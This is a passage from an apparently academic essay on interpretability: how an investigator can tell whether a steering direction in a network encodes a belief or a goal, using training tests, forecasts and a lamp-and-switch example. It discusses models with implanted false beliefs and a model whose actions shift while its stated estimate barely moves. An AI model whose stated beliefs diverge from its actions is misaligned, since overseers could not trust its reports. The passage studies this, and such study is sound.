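If the researchers reward the network for light but make sure the lamp never comes on, the network may gradually stop using the switch, even if it began with a firm goal. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the direction had represented a belief, when the training had actually removed the goal. Training on reports of how often lamps light would be a fairer test because it doesn't reward or punish any action. The researchers should still test the network with a working lamp afterwards, since Nutter and colleagues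 found that documents can also disturb preferences.

Beliefs learned in training can be hard to change with a prompt. Slocum and colleagues asked a model with implanted false beliefs to reason longer before answering and to look for contradictions, but this made almost no difference. An investigator who used only prompts could therefore mistake such a belief for a goal, even though further training on accurate documents might correct the belief.

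The investigator should therefore collect both kinds of evidence and report the results separately. After further training, the investigator also has to find the direction again, because the old vector may no longer represent the same thing. It isn't known whether two models trained to make the same prediction, one from examples of results and the other directly from the target probability, would stop making it equally fast. Li and colleagues leave this useful comparison open.

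### What the two tests can settle together

Running both tests can identify a firm optimistic belief even if no practical amount of evidence would shift it, because the belief affects forecasts made with the action held fixed. It can also identify a preference that the network learned by counting, because such a preference changes with evidence but does not affect those forecasts.

Comparing actions when forecasts are equal also distinguishes the preference in a generalised free energy agent from optimism that researchers hold fixed. Neither test can make this distinction alone.

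A belief could still be mistaken for a goal if it affected the network's actions but not the forecasts the investigator collected. In one of Li and colleagues' models, a steering vector changed how the model continued a series of coin tosses but moved its stated estimate by at most half a percentage point. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a stated probability has testable content only if it relates to the agent's actions. Collecting forecasts in several ways reduces the risk, because a model's answers can depend on how it is asked. A model that Slocum and colleagues had given a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

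An investigator would make a similar mistake with a network that stores only an overall score for each option. Raising the score for turning the switch on would change the network's actions but not its forecasts, so the score would look like a goal even if it came from optimism. To tell whether light is the network's final goal or a means to something else, the investigator would also have to change what the light leads to.

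A desire about something the network can't control is even harder to detect. If a direction represents only a wish for dry weather, steering along it should change neither the network's actions nor its forecasts, so the direction would appear to do nothing. If steering made the network choose the drier of two towns without changing its forecast for either, that would be evidence of a goal, but the goal might only be to stay dry.
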